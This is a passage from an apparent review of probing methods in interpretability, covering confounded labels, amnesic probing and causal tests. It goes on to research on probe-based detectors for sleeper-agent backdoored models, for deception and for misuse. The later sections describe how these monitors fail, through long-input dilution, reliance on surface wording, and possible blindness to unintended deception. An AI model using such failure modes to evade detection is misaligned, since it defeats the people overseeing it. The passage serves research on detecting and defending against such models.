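Better controls have helped less with the analyst's choice of label. In Hinton's family trees, the youngest people and the unmarried people are the same people, so a probe trained to find one group would be identical to a probe trained to find the other, with the same selectivity. Only new examples, such as an unmarried grandparent, could distinguish the two descriptions.

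Words raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. For instance, part of speech correlates with word frequency, so a probe may partly be detecting frequency. Belinkov adds that researchers can probe only for properties that someone has labelled, and that the available datasets mostly cover English and a limited set of properties. In 2020 Michael and colleagues tried to relax this limit by letting a probe form its own groups within a known property. Some groups matched familiar categories, and others had no standard label. The researchers had to interpret the groups themselves, as the analysts of cluster trees had done.

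Ivanova and colleagues describe encoders, which reverse a probe by predicting the activations from the property. An encoder can show how much of a layer's activity a label leaves unexplained. For example, a probe might identify plural subjects from a layer's activity 95% of the time, even though grammatical number explains only 1% of the variation in that activity. Someone who saw only the probe's score might think the layer mainly represents number.

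### Information that the network does not use

A probe can detect information that plays no part in the network's answers. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden activations. Information can pass through a network just because nothing removes it, as may have happened with the number of objects in Wiles and Ollila's larger network.

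To test whether the network depends on what a probe has found, researchers can remove it and see what changes. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, they subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's weight vector $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 1), then $h \cdot w$ is 4 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 2, so we subtract $2w$ from $h$ and get (1, −1). Its dot product with $w$ is 0, so the probe can no longer tell one input from another. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat until linear probes fail.

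The early studies could remove individual units, but Elazar and colleagues used a method that can remove a property spread across all the units. They found that a high probing score for a property did not reliably predict how much removing it would hurt a language model's performance. Models may therefore make little use of properties that are easy to decode.

Giulianelli and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result in 2018. They used a probe for the grammatical number of the subject to adjust a language model's hidden states. This had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The probe had evidently detected information that the model used. Together, the two studies suggest that this needs to be tested for each probe.

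Causal tests have therefore reduced the third old problem, but they have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that erasing a property may leave traces of it or damage something else. If performance stays the same, the model may also have a backup, like the redundant units in the ablation example. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm the model even if the model did not process that information until several layers later.

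### Probes on large language models

Researchers now use probes for many practical purposes. *LPASS* (2025), a study of finding security flaws in computer code with compressed language models, describes the usual arrangement of a linear probe after each layer. It lists earlier uses, including document ranking, the study of hallucinations and the reduction of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes probing saved copies of a model from different stages of training. This can show when a property, such as a shared code for several languages, becomes readable. Tenorio and colleagues had tracked the separation of vowels and consonants similarly by drawing a cluster tree at each stage.

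Barez and colleagues regard a successful probe as evidence that information is present, and recommend using it to suggest hypotheses for causal tests. They advise researchers to report control tasks, choose the simplest adequate probe, and repeat experiments with different random seeds and data splits. They consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probing results.

Detecting one particular danger can be a more reasonable use, because a warning signal can help even if nobody knows why it works. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year was 2024. They built a detector from a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, averaging the activations after the answer "yes" and subtracting the average after "no". These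 examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They then scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto the direction given by this difference. A randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two kinds of prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents danger. The same method also may not detect a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it, since its activations might change much less.

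Even an accurate detector can raise too many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. The researchers considered the method promising but not yet adequate as a robust defence.

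Probes can also fail when the data change. In 2025, Cheng Wang and colleagues studied probes that detect malicious requests and found that high scores on familiar kinds of data did not carry over to new kinds. Simple classifiers using only short word sequences from the prompt did about as well as the probes. The probes had apparently learned to recognise typical wording and trigger words more than harmful intent. Tests on held-out prompts had not revealed this because those prompts came from the same collections as the training data and had similar wording.

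Probes can also fail because of input length. In 2026 Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes for detecting misuse of its Gemini models generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. Averaging scores across words can cause this. Suppose a probe gives a score of 1 to each of 20 suspicious words and 0 to all the others. The average is 0.2 in a prompt of 100 words but only 0.002 in one of 10,000, so a threshold that works for short prompts will miss the long one. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but then a longer text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.
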